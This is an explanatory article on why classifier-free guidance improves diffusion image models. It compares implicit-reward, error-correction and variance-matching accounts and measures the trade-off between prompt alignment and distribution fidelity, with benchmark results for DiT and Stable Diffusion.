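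Suppose two classes are equally common and the network assigns an image a density of 0.9 under the first class and 0.3 under the second. The unconditional density should then be 0.6. If the network has learned 0.4 instead, Bayes' rule gives the first class a probability of 0.5 × 0.9/0.4 = 1.125, which exceeds 1. Ho and Salimans warned that classifiers derived from an inaccurate generative model can be inconsistent and lose their guarantees.

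Writing m(x) for the average of the learned class densities and u(x) for the learned unconditional density separates the two parts of the reward:

log [p(x|c)/u(x)] = log [p(x|c)/m(x)] + log [m(x)/u(x)].

The first part is a proper class log-probability plus a constant. The second is the same for every class and rewards images that the unconditional model underestimates relative to the conditional models. Guidance at scale γ still has a KL-optimal target if both densities exist, but part of its reward does not depend on the condition.

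A good classification score does not rule this out. Metzer and colleagues used the log-ratio to sort 300 held-out photographs into ten ImageNet classes and reached 91% accuracy with DiT-XL/2. But u(x) cancels when classes are compared for the same image, so the accuracy would be the same however wrong the unconditional model was.

### Correcting errors instead of following a reward

On a rival account, guidance is useful because it contrasts a better model with a worse one. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras et al., 2024) argues that a weak model makes the same errors as a strong one, only larger, so moving away from the weak model's prediction cancels the errors. In CFG, the unconditional model is the weaker one because it has a harder task, as *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) explains, and because it gets less training.

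If the strong model's error is e and the weak model's is ke, the guided error is

γe + (1−γ)ke = [1 − η(k−1)] e.

For k = 3, the error disappears at γ = 1.5 and changes sign at higher scales. In autoguidance, Karras and colleagues replace the unconditional model with a smaller or less trained version of the conditional one. Both models receive the same condition, so there is no difference in conditioning to amplify.

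The formula for guidance fits both accounts, because the ratio of a strong model to a weak one also defines an implicit reward. *AudioMoG* (2025) describes CFG as a mixture of both effects, in which correcting the score removes outliers, while amplifying the condition can skew the distribution and reduce diversity. The weak class separation that MCLR is meant to repair also suggests model error.

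Changing one factor at a time would give better evidence. If error correction is the main cause, the γ that brings images closest to real ones should fall towards 1 as the model improves, and guiding with a weak conditional model should work about as well as guiding with an unconditional one. If the class reward is the main cause, guidance should keep improving the match to the condition even in a nearly perfect model, while its images become less representative of real ones. Higher scores alone would not establish either account. For example, CFGRL's gains with yes-or-no labels appeared where changing γ should not have changed the target.

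Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026) provide several such tests in *Guidance as Variance Matching*. They trained a small ImageNet model with two random seeds and used a much larger model to approximate the exact prediction. At high noise, the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions was fifteen times the small model's error and consisted almost entirely of label information, and guidance made FID worse. At lower noise, the difference was smaller than the model's error, and guidance improved FID by 4% to 10%.

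This favours error correction, although a difference smaller than the model's error isn't necessarily error. The share of the difference that depended on the random seed grew from 17% to 42%, so more than half was still common to both training runs. The common part could be label information or an error that both runs shared.

A second test counts against the simplest error-correction explanation. If guidance cancelled errors, the guided prediction should be closer to the clean image. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the published scale of γ = 4.5 increased the denoising error at every step, by up to four times. For most of the models tested, the scale with the lowest error was 1 or less. The reward account is consistent with this, because sampling from a sharper distribution requires different predictions. However, the test used noised real images, and guided samples may pass through other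 states where the model's errors differ.

The third result is hard to explain under either account. Backour and colleagues combined Stable Diffusion 1.5 with CommonCanvas, a model trained on Creative Commons images. Moving either model's prediction away from the other's improved both FID and FD-DINOv2. Error correction predicts a gain in only one direction, and the implicit reward changes sign when the models swap roles. Two other pairs gave the same result, but not every pair did.

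Backour and colleagues propose a third explanation, that guidance restores variance missing from the denoiser's predictions. Each prediction is an average over many possible images, so the predictions vary less than real images do. Choosing γ to match the variance of the data gives 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with the published 7.5. Across eleven models, the calculated and published scales had a rank correlation of 0.96, which is impressive for a rule without tuning. However, low variance in the predictions is not itself a fault, because an unguided sampler with exact predictions and small enough steps reproduces the data. The explanation therefore depends on imperfect networks or large steps. Backour and colleagues also acknowledge that it leaves out the information in the condition.

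### The price of a closer match

Metzer and colleagues measure what guidance gains and what it costs without deciding why it helps. They call the rise in the average log-ratio "alignment gain" and the KL divergence from the conditional distribution "perception cost". Along the frontier formed by the gamma-powered distributions,

d(cost)/d(gain) = η = 1/β.

At γ = 2, a small further gain in alignment requires an equal increase in KL divergence, and at γ = 5 it requires an increase of four times the gain. Because the frontier is convex, this ratio keeps rising as alignment increases.

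For the zebra class, guided sampling at γ = 3 had a KL divergence of at least 10.1, while the gamma-powered distribution with the same gain would have a divergence of 3.9. At γ = 5 the figures were 43 and 11. Up to γ = 3, the outputs for all ten classes tested were off the frontier. At γ = 5, the estimates for volcanoes, coral reefs and football helmets were too imprecise to show whether their outputs were off it.

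The penalty for a closer match also depends on the condition. Alignment rose quickly for goldfish images but slowly for coral reefs, even at a high penalty. Changing the sampler can help. Adaptive projected guidance, which modifies the guidance direction to reduce oversaturation, gained about 20% to 30% more alignment than CFG at the same penalty on three FLUX.2 prompts, but on six DiT-XL/2 classes the difference ranged from −15% to +19%.

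One drawback of guidance is that samples become less varied. The rise in KL divergence from the *unconditional* distribution equals the alignment gain plus the perception cost, so both reduce the share of the model's range that its samples cover. In FLUX.2 samples of corgis in space, all the dogs had the same pose by γ = 6.25.

The "perception cost" is measured relative to the unguided model, so it can rise when guidance corrects that model's errors. The name is therefore misleading if it suggests that images look worse. In all 100 ImageNet classes tested, the cost rose together with a feature-based distance between guided and unguided images, but that distance has the same limitation.

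Backour and colleagues' measurements on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium show how much the choice of standard matters. The human ratings come from an informal blind test in which 41 people cast 1,458 votes on pairs of images generated at several guidance settings.

| γ | FID (lower is better) | FD-DINOv2 (lower is better) | CLIP score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 13.40 | 251.4 | 0.2613 | 874 |
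| 2.4 | 15.60 | 227.1 | 0.2680 | 985 |
| 4.14 | 20.15 | 240.0 | 0.2713 | 1048 |
| 11.5 | 23.26 | 280.5 | 0.2740 | not tested |

The CLIP score, which measures how well images match the prompt, improved as γ increased, while FID was best at γ = 1.6 and FD-DINOv2 at γ = 2.4. People preferred the images at γ = 4.14 to those at either of these values, even though they were further from real images by both FID and FD-DINOv2 than those at γ = 2.4.
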